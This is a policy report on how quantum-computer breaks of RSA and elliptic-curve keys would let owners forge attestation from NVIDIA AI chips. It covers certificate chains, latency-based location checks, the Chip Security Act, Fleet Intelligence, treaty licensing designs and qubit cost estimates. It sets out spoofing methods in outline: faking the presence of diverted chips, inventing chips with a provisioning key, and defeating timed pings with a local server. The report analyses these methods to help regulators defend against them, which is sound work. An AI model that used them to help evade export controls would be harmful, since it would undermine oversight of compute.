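# Governance options for AI chips whose attestation becomes forgeable

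## How AI chips prove their identity, and what a forger could fake

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for training and running large AI models. The best known are the data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them, so chips are one of the few parts of AI development that a government can count and license. The United States restricts their export, and several proposals for international agreements on AI would limit or track how many each party holds.

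Sending an inspector to look at every chip is slow and expensive. Newer chips can be checked remotely through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of what it is and what state it is in. The signature depends on a secret key that the manufacturer fixes inside the chip. Many chips now in use have RSA or elliptic-curve keys, which a large quantum computer could break. Someone with the broken key could then produce the same signed statement on a computer with no AI chip in it.

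An export-licensing authority or treaty body would then have to decide how to treat chips that still run but whose proofs are worthless. Very little writing addresses that question directly. Most of the useful guidance comes from analogies with retiring old cryptography, arms-control counting and nuclear safeguards, and it helps only once it is clear which proofs fail and which do not.

### Keys and signatures

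A digital signature scheme uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and combines it with a message to produce a signature. The holder can share the public key with anyone, who can then use it to check that the signature fits the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails.

In elliptic-curve schemes, the private key is a whole number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on a curve, obtained by adding *d* copies of a fixed point *G* together (*Q* = *dG*). Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but computing *d* from *Q* on the curve P-384, which uses 384-bit keys, would take the best known method on ordinary computers about 2^192 steps, more than anyone can carry out. RSA, the older scheme, similarly relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors.

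### The exchange, step by step

NVIDIA publishes little about the inner workings of attestation on its GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 paper from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the process for the H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, by intercepting calls in the company's driver and verification software. NVIDIA burns a device key, unique to each chip, into fuses during manufacture. The chip then mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (its built-in software) to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. An exchange runs as follows:

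1. The verifier collects five certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device key, and the driver supplies those for the key that certified the device, for the chip model and for the manufacturer's root key. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
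2. The verifier checks each signature up to the root, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The verifier requests a report and sends a fresh random number, or nonce, with the request.
4. The GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash (a short one-way digest) of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
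5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then fetches the manufacturer's signed list of approved values for that firmware and driver, and compares. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

This series of signatures from the root down to the chip is the certificate chain. The GPU refuses to run firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but the last step is still needed because signed firmware may have flaws or NVIDIA may have withdrawn it, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues pointed out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025).

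The nonce stops an owner from replaying an old valid report after the chip has gone, provided that the verifier chooses the number. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switch trays that connect GPUs in its GB200 racks, makes the nonce optional in one interface. If the caller leaves it out, a controller on the board generates one. An authority that accepted such reports would be relying on the owner's hardware to ensure they were fresh, so a licence condition ought to require a nonce from the authority.

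NVIDIA built this attestation system for cloud customers who wanted assurance about a rented GPU. The customer runs the check and distrusts the cloud operator. A licensing authority would instead suspect the chip's owner, who has the chip on site and years to work on it. The system isn't designed to withstand elaborate physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the silicon, though Gu and colleagues note that these are likely to destroy the chip.

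An owner can also cheat without breaking any key, by forwarding the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and passing back its reply. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers speaking at a confidential-computing conference, listed these relay attacks and component substitution among the reasons for binding separate parts into one trusted system. Location checks are meant to prevent relaying. But a relayed reply still has to come from a real, working chip, so until someone can compute the keys, a count of distinct device keys cannot exceed the number of chips that exist.

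### What a quantum computer changes

A sufficiently large quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, a method published in 1994 that recovers an elliptic-curve or RSA private key from the public key in a feasible number of steps. The forger needs only the public key, which the chip supplies in its certificate at every attestation. Stealing a key today requires attacking the chip itself, which may ruin it. If such a computer existed, the chip's owner could instead read the certificate and compute the key elsewhere, leaving the chip intact.

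An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and read it years later, so secrets are already at risk. A forged signature, however, is useful only if someone can make it before the check takes place. This helps the regulator, because attestations that an authority received and filed before any machine could forge them remain good evidence of what was true then.

The consequences depend on which key the forger computes. With a chip's device key, a forger can certify their own attestation key and sign any report in that one chip's name. With only the chip's attestation key, the forger can sign false reports until a firmware update, when the chip derives a new attestation key.

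The keys higher in the chain are far fewer and far more useful to a forger. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates*, which covers its switch trays, describes a root authority at the top, an intermediate key held at headquarters, and below it several provisioning keys for each manufacturing site, which directly certify the identity of each device. (A TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a small security chip on the board.) A forger who computed one provisioning key could certify any number of devices, all with valid chains up to the genuine root, so the verifier's own copy of the root certificate would not expose them.

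| Private key the forger has computed | What it allows | Does an earlier register of device public keys stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key of one chip | False reports for that chip until its firmware changes | No |
| Device key of one chip | False reports for that chip, indefinitely | No |
| Manufacturer's certifying key | Valid papers for any number of invented chips | Yes |
| Key that signs approved firmware values | Altered firmware passes as approved | No; an archive of the approved values does |

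The last row concerns a chip's state more than its existence, but the certificates involved can stay valid for many years. The wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, from the internet standards body IETF, reproduces a certificate for the key NVIDIA uses to sign reference values for its ConnectX-7 network adapter. The key uses P-384, and the certificate is valid until the end of 2039.

### Which chips count as legacy

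For policy purposes, a legacy chip is a deployed AI chip whose attestation relies on an RSA or elliptic-curve key that cannot be replaced in the field. Public information about which algorithms deployed chips use for attestation is incomplete.

NVIDIA says the on-chip root of trust and attested boot arrived with its Hopper generation, so older GPUs have no comparable proof of identity to lose. Each Hopper H100 carries its own elliptic-curve key pair. Blackwell, the next generation, very likely uses an elliptic-curve key too, though NVIDIA's documents don't quite settle it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the GPU but leaves algorithms out of scope. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical to Hopper's, with the same software and verification steps. The switch trays of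 the GB200 racks, which house Blackwell GPUs, are better documented. All five of their attesting components sign with ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature, on the P-384 curve. Which curve the GPUs use hardly matters, since Shor's algorithm applies to them all.

It is less clear whether GPUs on Vera Rubin, the newest platform, have a post-quantum device key, meaning one whose signatures are designed to resist quantum as well as ordinary computers. When NVIDIA announced full production, it advertised hardware-level attestation for the whole rack, which is no evidence either way about the key. Networking parts from the same period suggest the older algorithms. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the NVLink 6 switch and the ConnectX-9 adapter attest over version 1.1 of SPDM, the industry protocol by which components identify themselves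 to each other. That version predates the first post-quantum signature standards, which the US standards agency NIST finalised in 2024. This does not prove that a Rubin GPU lacks a post-quantum device key, but an authority would do best to treat the chip as legacy until the manufacturer documents such a key, GPU by GPU, since the manufacturer can easily answer the question and the authority cannot.

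The test also depends on whether anyone can replace the key. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the certificate chain on one of the company's network processors. The upper certificates come with the device's software image, and the lowest two are regenerated at each boot. Between them is a certificate that NVIDIA writes into protected memory at production. An update might change the algorithm used above and below that certificate, but the chip's identity would still depend on the certificate written at production.

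The Trusted Computing Group, the standards body for TPMs, makes a similar distinction. *Quantum-Ready Hardware May Not Be What It Seems* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the group separates TPMs that already meet its post-quantum requirements from those that a secure field upgrade could bring into compliance, and that the upgrade process must itself be quantum-safe. The same test would work for AI chips. A firmware update that gave a GPU a new post-quantum key could take it out of the legacy class if the authority recorded the new public key before any break and the new key came from a secret in the chip that the old public key does not expose. If the new key were instead derived from the old private key, an attacker who recovered the old key could compute the new one. The group also cautions that one compliant component does not make a whole machine compliant, so in a rack with dozens of attesting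 parts, each part would need to be checked.

### The two frauds

For a body that counts chips or tracks where they go, two deceptions matter most.

In the first case, a chip still appears to be present after it has left. A company imports a thousand licensed GPUs, sells some of them to a buyer the licence forbids, and keeps copies of their certificates. Once the company can compute the private keys, it can use an ordinary server to answer each challenge as if it were the missing chip, returning the right nonce and the approved firmware values. The forger must break one device key for each missing chip.

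In the second case, a party declares chips that never existed. Most rules cap what a party may hold, but some parties still have reason to overstate their stock. A reseller that has lost track of a shipment, or diverted it, may need fake chips to show in its place. Any agreement that cuts holdings in proportion to a declared starting stock, or gives credit for scrapped chips, also rewards a party for declaring too many at the start. One provisioning key is enough to forge the whole fleet.

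Revocation works poorly against chips that a forger has invented. The service that reports a certificate's status tracks which certificates have been revoked, and its protocol allows it to answer "good" for a certificate the manufacturer never issued. NVIDIA could revoke the compromised provisioning key, but that would also invalidate the certificates of every genuine chip certified with it.

A register of the public keys of every legacy chip the manufacturer has made, compiled before any break, solves this. A chip whose key is missing from the register would be rejected, however good its certificates looked. NVIDIA already runs its own certificate authority for its devices, so it is the obvious supplier of the entries. Alternatively, an outside authority could certify each chip's existing key with a post-quantum signature, which would give the same protection. A specification from the Open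 Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, allows bodies other than the maker to issue identity certificates for a device's key, and BlueField-3 has spare slots for customers' own certificate chains.

Neither measure prevents the first fraud. The absent chip's public key is on the register, and the forger's signature matches it because the forger has computed the chip's private key. Storing only a hash of each public key would stop outsiders from using the register to find keys to attack, but the chip's owner already has the public key in the chip's certificate.

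Even to catch invented chips, the register needs to record more than keys, because a forger could borrow the identity of a real chip that has since been scrapped or that sits undeclared in another country. Recording each chip's holder and status would expose many of these borrowed identities as duplicates or as belonging to chips already written off. The register would also make forgery harder to scale, since faking a hundred chips would require breaking a hundred device keys instead of one provisioning key.

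### What survives a break

A forger who can fake a chip's attestation using its public key still can't put a physical chip in an empty server slot, so a person can visit the site and count the chips.

Electricity use gives coarse evidence of whether chips are still on site. The common server version of the H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so removing a thousand would cut demand by up to 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling. But an idle chip draws far less, and chips that are on the books but not on site could make the power drawn by undeclared chips look legitimate.

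A chip's speed is harder to fake than its signature. A verifier can set a task that needs an AI chip's full memory and throughput to finish by a deadline, and a server that has a stolen key but no such chip will be too slow. SAGE, one of the earlier systems that Gu and colleagues review, used a related method, checking a GPU from a protected area on an ordinary Intel processor without any change to the hardware. However, a timed task shows only that enough computing power was available, not which chip did the work. A different accelerator in another building could do it unless the timing also rules out a remote chip. The verifier would also have to test the whole declared fleet at once, because otherwise one fast chip could do the work of several in turn.

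Attestation reports from before the break remain useful only if the authority has held them since then or gave an outside party a hash of them at the time. A signature doesn't reliably show when it was made, so after a break anyone could produce a report that appears to be years old. A report preserved in either way shows that a particular chip existed and replied to a particular challenge on a known day, but it doesn't show where the chip has been since.

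## What export controls and proposed treaties ask of these proofs

A government can use a chip's signed reports to check four things: which chip is responding, roughly where it is, whether its firmware and settings are unchanged, and what work it has been doing. Someone who has computed the chip's private keys can fake all four, although a location check fails in an unusual way.

| Job | What a genuine chip's reply gives the authority | What the reply is worth once keys are forgeable |
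|---|---|---|
| Identity | Proof that one particular chip answered | Nothing: any computer with the key can answer as that chip |
| Location | An upper limit on the chip's distance from a known server | The limit still holds for the machine that answered, but not for the chip |
| Unchanged configuration | Signed hashes that match the manufacturer's approved values | Nothing: the forger copies the approved values into a false report |
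| Workload reporting | Signed counts of the computing the chip has done | Nothing: the forger chooses the counts |

Workload reporting is the least developed of the four. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms that governments might use. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and data traffic, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them as weak against an owner who wants to cheat. Some evidence about workloads needs no key. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

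### Timing a signed reply

Export controls depend most on proof of location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares several ways of locating a chip. Satellite positioning works badly inside data centres, and researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment. IAPS prefers a delay-based check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply.

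Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the one-way travel time is *T* milliseconds, the responding machine can be at most *D* = 200 × *T* kilometres away. A server measures the round-trip time, so it must halve that time before using the formula. A 10 ms round trip allows at most 5 ms each way, so the machine is within 1,000 km.

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is, because detours, congestion and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, nearly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. By the formula, a 356 ms reply could come from up to 35,600 km away, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart. An authority can set a time limit and treat the chip's location as unproven if the reply is slower, so that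 an owner gains nothing by adding delay.

The check has weaknesses even while the keys are sound. Radio and satellite links can carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious authority would read a 10 ms round trip as a distance of up to 1,500 km. IAPS expects that this stricter reading would often fail to clear chips that are nearby, perhaps more than half the time. The check is also weak near borders. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, which adds only 1 ms to a round trip. IAPS still thinks the check is worth having, since it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years and would catch careless smugglers.

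Suppose a licence lets a company run a thousand chips in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the authority's server in Singapore, and the server accepts only replies that arrive within 10 ms. If the company moved the chips to the Chinese mainland, more than 2,000 km from Singapore, each reply would take at least 20 ms, however good the connection. A relay in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help, because only the chip can sign a reply, and the relay would have to pass every challenge on to China and wait for the signature.

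Once the company can compute the private keys, it can send the chips to China and leave a copy of each key on an ordinary server in Kuala Lumpur. That one server could sign challenges locally for all thousand chips and reply within a few milliseconds. The authority could correctly conclude that the machine that answered is within 1,000 km of Singapore, but not that the chip is.

IAPS recommends placing more servers near sensitive areas and adding a central register of chips, but neither would solve this. More servers would locate the company's server more exactly, and the register would show that the chips are supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur. The forger might even pass more often than an honest operator, because it can put its one server on the fastest line available.

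IAPS acknowledges that all this assumes the chip can keep its key secret from its owner. It leaves the remaining cryptographic questions to later research.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to writing checks of this kind into export law. The original version of the Chip Security Act, from May 2025, would have required technology on the chip. It would have given exporters 180 days to add location verification to every covered chip, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a summary of the Senate bill.

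Later drafts gave the government more choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text from July of that year, listed four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certifications by an American company that all its chips are accounted for, provided that the company keeps continuous control of them;
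- location checks that time a signal to a trusted server, known as pings;
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce judges able to show location with significant confidence.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, quotes that version at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and reads it as letting the Commerce Department choose among these methods, any one of which would be enough. The Congressional Budget Office similarly expects "on-site audits, legal attestations, or location trackers" in its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The legal attestations are statements by companies and do not involve a chip's signature.

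Only the pings need a device key, so the Commerce Department could still enforce the Act if attestation were broken by requiring audits and company certifications, though it would need people to check them. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to add work for ten full-time staff and cost a total of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That covers writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. The estimate doesn't mention inspectors, so exporters or their customers would presumably pay for most of the audits.

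The March text has three other provisions that matter if keys become forgeable.

The Commerce Department would have one year to require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. A ping would therefore have to use the keys already in the chips. The department would then have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, a requirement for post-quantum device keys might not arrive until the end of 2030. It would apply to chips when someone exports or transfers them, so whether the department could impose it on chips that stay where they are would be a separate legal question.

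Companies would also have to tell the department whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, and report evidence of spoofing. This requirement works when a chip goes silent or replies too slowly. But a forged reply gives the expected confirmation, so the company has no failure to report, and the department would have to learn of the forgery some other way.

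Finally, the department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of where every exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it. The prospect of forgery strengthens the case, since a record that also listed each chip's public key could serve as the register that exposes invented chips.

As of 4 December 2026 the Act was not law. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reported for Bloomberg that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will very probably become law as part of this one. Eastland's sources said the text had changed little, and she describes a duty to use either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The final wording could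 still change the deadlines above.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. His account comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment.

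### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has since begun to run remote checks itself, through a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to NVIDIA's technical post, the owner of the chips installs a small program on each server. The program sends NVIDIA a stream of readings such as power use, temperature and faults. It also requests an attestation report from the GPU, and NVIDIA's verification service checks the report daily or on demand and marks it as a pass or a fail.

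On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive Jensen Huang appeared at a Senate hearing on smuggling, NVIDIA said that it would make the service compulsory for some customers abroad. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes these customers as cloud providers that specialise in AI computing, often called neoclouds. They will use the service to show the Commerce Department's auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA said that the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the company would also check customers' sites after delivery.

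NVIDIA did not announce a start date or the method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian news report. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

Fleet Intelligence depends on device keys for only part of what it does. NVIDIA's post limits attestation to the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service also monitors Hopper chips such as the H100, but without attestation, although those chips have device keys. For a Hopper chip, the authority would be relying on readings from software on the owner's server. That software's source code is public, and the post describes no signature by the chip on these readings. Even without a quantum computer, an owner could probably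 write a program that reports Hopper chips the owner no longer has.

A key break would matter much more for Blackwell. A company that had computed the device key of a missing Blackwell chip could pass the daily check indefinitely, but it would also have to invent believable temperature, power and fault readings and keep them consistent from day to day. An authority could compare the claimed power use with the site's electricity meter.

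It is less clear how far the location check depends on keys. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server readings and communications latency, which would make it a form of the timed reply. NVIDIA's technical post does not mention latency, and mentions location only as a way for customers to group machines by site. If the service times the server's replies without requiring a signature from each GPU, it locates the server and not the chips, even today. An authority that accepts Fleet Intelligence reports should ask NVIDIA whether each timed reply carries the GPU's own signature.

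### Treaty proposals

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he wants to go further next year, with a law that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. Several proposals for international agreements rely on the same idea. These are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to Ansari, and they depend on mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need.

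The "Global Compute Pause Button" proposed by Ramiah and colleagues would stop chips after a set number of operations unless they had a fresh licence, and would list them in an international register. For the register, each chip must prove its identity to the authority, so the register depends on device keys and is open to the frauds those keys allow. The licence depends instead on the secrecy of the authority's own signing key, because the authority signs the licence and the chip checks the signature.

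Petrie's design for such licences shows what would happen if someone computed that key. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To refill the allowance:

1. The block generates a random number.
2. The authority signs a licence that contains the number.
3. The block checks the signature and restores the allowance.

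Ten thousand of these blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would take up less than 1% of an H100. They check the signature with ECDSA, which a quantum computer could break. The authority's public keys sit in mask ROM, memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes when it makes the chip.

Breaking a licensing key stored in mask ROM would be worse than breaking a device key. Mask ROM is set by the pattern used to print the chips, so every chip printed from that pattern holds the same public keys. A forger who computed one matching private key could write licences for all of them, whereas faking the presence of a thousand chips takes a thousand device keys. The authority could not replace the key, because nobody can rewrite mask ROM after manufacture. The manufacturer would have to include a post-quantum public key, and the circuits to use it, from the start.

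Petrie and colleagues have also proposed FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee), which puts enforcement in a single extra processor. The processor sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The enclosure would protect the processor's key from physical extraction, but not from a quantum computer. FlexHEG's advantage is that its signature scheme is still undecided. Petrie and colleagues recommend building on open-source security chip designs, and they could require post-quantum keys before anyone manufactures the hardware.

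That choice would come too late for the chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, metering would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A treaty signed sooner would have to count chips that have today's device keys, or do without attestation.

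Ansari argues that a treaty does not need tamper-proof hardware as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, which is how nuclear safeguards work. That standard is sensible for physical attacks, but computing a key from public information leaves no mark on the chip, so inspectors could find every enclosure intact at a site running on forged licences.

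## Estimating when keys could be broken, and how many

Whether forged replies could hide ten missing chips or a whole data centre depends on how long a quantum computer takes to compute each key. No existing machine can compute one, but in 2026 several teams published designs detailed enough to give the machine's size and speed. Their estimated times per key range from under half an hour to more than a month.

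A physical qubit is one hardware element, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped ion, that holds a unit of quantum information and often makes errors. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits whose errors a control system keeps correcting to keep the group reliable through a long calculation.

### Estimates for 256-bit keys

Most of the estimates are for secp256k1, the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses for signatures. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attack would need fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits and take 18 to 23 minutes per key. Most of the team work at Google, and the paper appeared in PRX Quantum.

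The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are three-qubit operations. The smaller of the team's two circuits uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the faster one uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. If the control system takes 10 microseconds to react at each gate and other delays add 5 microseconds, the faster circuit takes 70 million × 15 microseconds, or about 18 minutes.

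Google withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, and instead published a cryptographic proof that it has them. Babbush and colleagues later patched a software bug that undermined the first version of the proof. The estimate no longer depends on the proof, because *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives a full design with about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer Toffoli gates.

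A trapped-ion computer could be much smaller but would be far slower. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* that each attempt would take 19,397 physical qubits and 25.7 days. All work at IonQ, an American company that builds such machines. Their circuit is about as large as Google's, with some 1,450 logical qubits and 40 million Toffoli gates, but each step takes longer. Ivezic (2026), a quantum-security consultant, reports in *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* that there are 75 million successive steps of up to 29.5 milliseconds each. An attempt would succeed 63% of the time on the IonQ team's main estimate and 41% on a more cautious one, so breaking a key would take 41 to 63 days on average.

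*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the French company Alice & Bob, estimates that even a small machine, with roughly 30,000 "cat" qubits, could break a key in about an hour. It describes the estimate as a rough upper bound. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

The number of logical qubits alone is a poor measure of the threat. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) describes a method that needs only 1,193 logical qubits but takes 22 runs of about 540 billion Toffoli gates each. At Google's 15 microseconds per gate, breaking one key would take nearly six years.

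### RSA keys and AI-designed circuits

RSA-2048 is the usual public benchmark for quantum attacks, but it is harder to break than the elliptic curves. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a machine with 22,593 cat qubits would take 3.14 days to break an RSA-2048 key, roughly 70 times as long as a machine of similar size would take to break a key on the Bitcoin curve. An authority that watched only for RSA-2048 to be broken would probably notice the danger to elliptic-curve device keys too late.

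AI systems are now helping to reduce the quantum computing resources needed to break keys. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used a large language model to search for better designs for the whole RSA-2048 circuit. Earlier automated searches had improved only individual components, including the point addition used in attacks on elliptic curves. The largest saving came from sharing each table lookup among up to 24 primes at a time instead of repeating it for every prime, as the previous design did.

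The main difficulty was checking the results. Some of the new circuits can fail through arithmetic overflows with a probability of around one in ten billion, which random testing would almost never catch, so the team bounded the probability of those failures mathematically. The resulting circuit uses 2,433 logical qubits and about 980 million expected Toffoli gates. The 2025 design by Google's Craig Gidney used fewer logical qubits, 1,435, but 6.4 billion Toffoli gates. The new circuit still needs about 14 times as many gates as Google's faster circuit for a 256-bit curve.

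The practical difficulty for an authority is that attacks can become easier without any advance in hardware. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), an assessment of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, cites a 2022 estimate that breaking the Bitcoin curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. Google's 2026 estimate is less than a six-hundredth of that. A rule that set the danger point at a fixed number of qubits could be out of date within a year.

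### What P-384 keys add

NVIDIA's documented attestation keys use P-384, but most published hardware estimates are for shorter keys. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates, according to Ivezic, that breaking a key on the 256-bit NIST curve P-256 would take a few days with 26,000 atoms.

Schrottenloher's circuit adds points on the curve, handling 16 bits at a time, and needs 28 additions for a 256-bit key. By the same method, a 384-bit key would need 44. The number of gates in each addition grows with the square of the key length, so each would need 2.25 times as many gates, and the whole circuit about 3.5 times as many. The number of logical qubits grows in proportion to the key length, from about 1,200 to roughly 1,750.

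Breaking P-384 may also take more gates because its prime is less convenient for the arithmetic. The prime that defines secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, is extremely close to a power of two, which simplifies the calculation, and Schrottenloher's circuit for an arbitrary prime needs about 45% more gates. A circuit built for P-384's prime might recover part of the difference. Breaking a P-384 key would therefore take between 3.5 and 5 times as many gates as breaking a key on Bitcoin's curve, still well below the count for RSA-2048.

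On a machine like Google's, that means one to two hours per key and more physical qubits. On IonQ's, it means three to four months per attempt. Ivezic puts the chance of a memory failure in IonQ's design at 23% over 25.7 days. An attack on a P-384 key would have to protect more qubits for several times as long, so most attempts would probably fail. IonQ would have to add ions for stronger error correction before its machine could threaten these keys.

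### Today's machines and the doubts about the estimates

As of June 2026, the largest machines that *Quantum Horizon* lists had 1,121 physical qubits (IBM) and 1,180 (Atom Computing). The record for logical qubits was 96, demonstrated by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. The largest trapped-ion machine of its type that Ivezic knows of has 98 ions, about 1/200 of the number IonQ's design needs. IonQ says it will produce a 10,000-qubit system in 2027 and that a machine on the scale of its design matches its roadmap for around 2028.

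Ivezic considers the IonQ paper the most careful public accounting of such an attack on any hardware, but he doubts that the roadmap will make the attack possible so soon. The design assumes that two-qubit operations fail once in 10,000. IonQ has achieved that rate, but only with two ions, and nobody has published comparable figures for thousands of ions moving around a chip. When Ivezic put an error rate of 1.5 in 10,000 into the paper's formula, the chance of memory failure rose from 23% to 89%. At 2 in 10,000, an attempt would almost certainly fail. The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and stronger error correction would help but require more ions.

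The design also relies on extrapolation from simulations of its error-correcting code at higher error rates. The team used a fitted curve to predict the code's behaviour about four orders of magnitude below the lowest simulated point. No one has built a block of the code. The machine would also have to correct errors in real time continuously for 26 days.

Google's assumptions are closer to demonstrated hardware. It assumes an error rate of one in 1,000, which matches that of its existing processors, and qubits that connect only to their neighbours on a flat chip. The difficulty is scale, since the design needs almost 5,000 times as many qubits as the 105 on Google's Willow chip. The cat-qubit estimate requires the largest improvement in qubit quality. To break RSA-2048, the qubits would have to avoid one type of error for about 100 years, or for about an hour if the builder doubled the number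 of qubits. Even a much smaller test calculation would require two months, which is far longer than anything yet measured.

These doubts make a break by 2028 look unlikely, but they don't establish a later date. Babbush and colleagues argue that progress comes in jumps, as a laboratory overcomes successive obstacles to scaling. A team that had overcome them all before attacking even a 32-bit key might break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. The lack of public demonstrations on small keys is therefore weak evidence of safety.

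### From hours per key to keys per year

A forger can compute *M* × 365 × *p* / *t* keys in a year, where *M* is the number of machines, *t* is the days per attempt and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The table applies this formula to one machine of each design. The P-384 column uses the scaling above and assumes that each builder adds enough qubits to keep the success rate the same.

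| Design | Average time per 256-bit key | 256-bit keys per machine-year | P-384 keys per machine-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häner and colleagues, trapped ions | 41 to 63 days | 6 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, cat qubits | About 1 hour | About 8,500 | 1,700 to 2,400 |
| Babbush and colleagues, superconducting | 18 to 23 minutes | 23,000 to 29,000 | 4,500 to 8,000 |

Breaking 1,000 device keys at 25.7 days each would take 70 machine-years, or about 110 if failed attempts are included. At ten minutes each, breaking 100,000 keys would take less than two machine-years.

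Ten minutes per key slightly underestimates the time a forger would need. Babbush and colleagues give a figure of 9 to 12 minutes, but it applies to a machine that has completed the first half of the calculation before receiving the public key. That preparation matters to a thief trying to intercept a Bitcoin payment, whereas a chip forger has known the public keys for years and cares only about total machine time. However, the first half is the same for every key on a curve, and the team notes that a machine can reuse it to compute nine keys in one run. For a fleet whose keys are all on one curve, this would cut the average to between 10 and 13 minutes per key.

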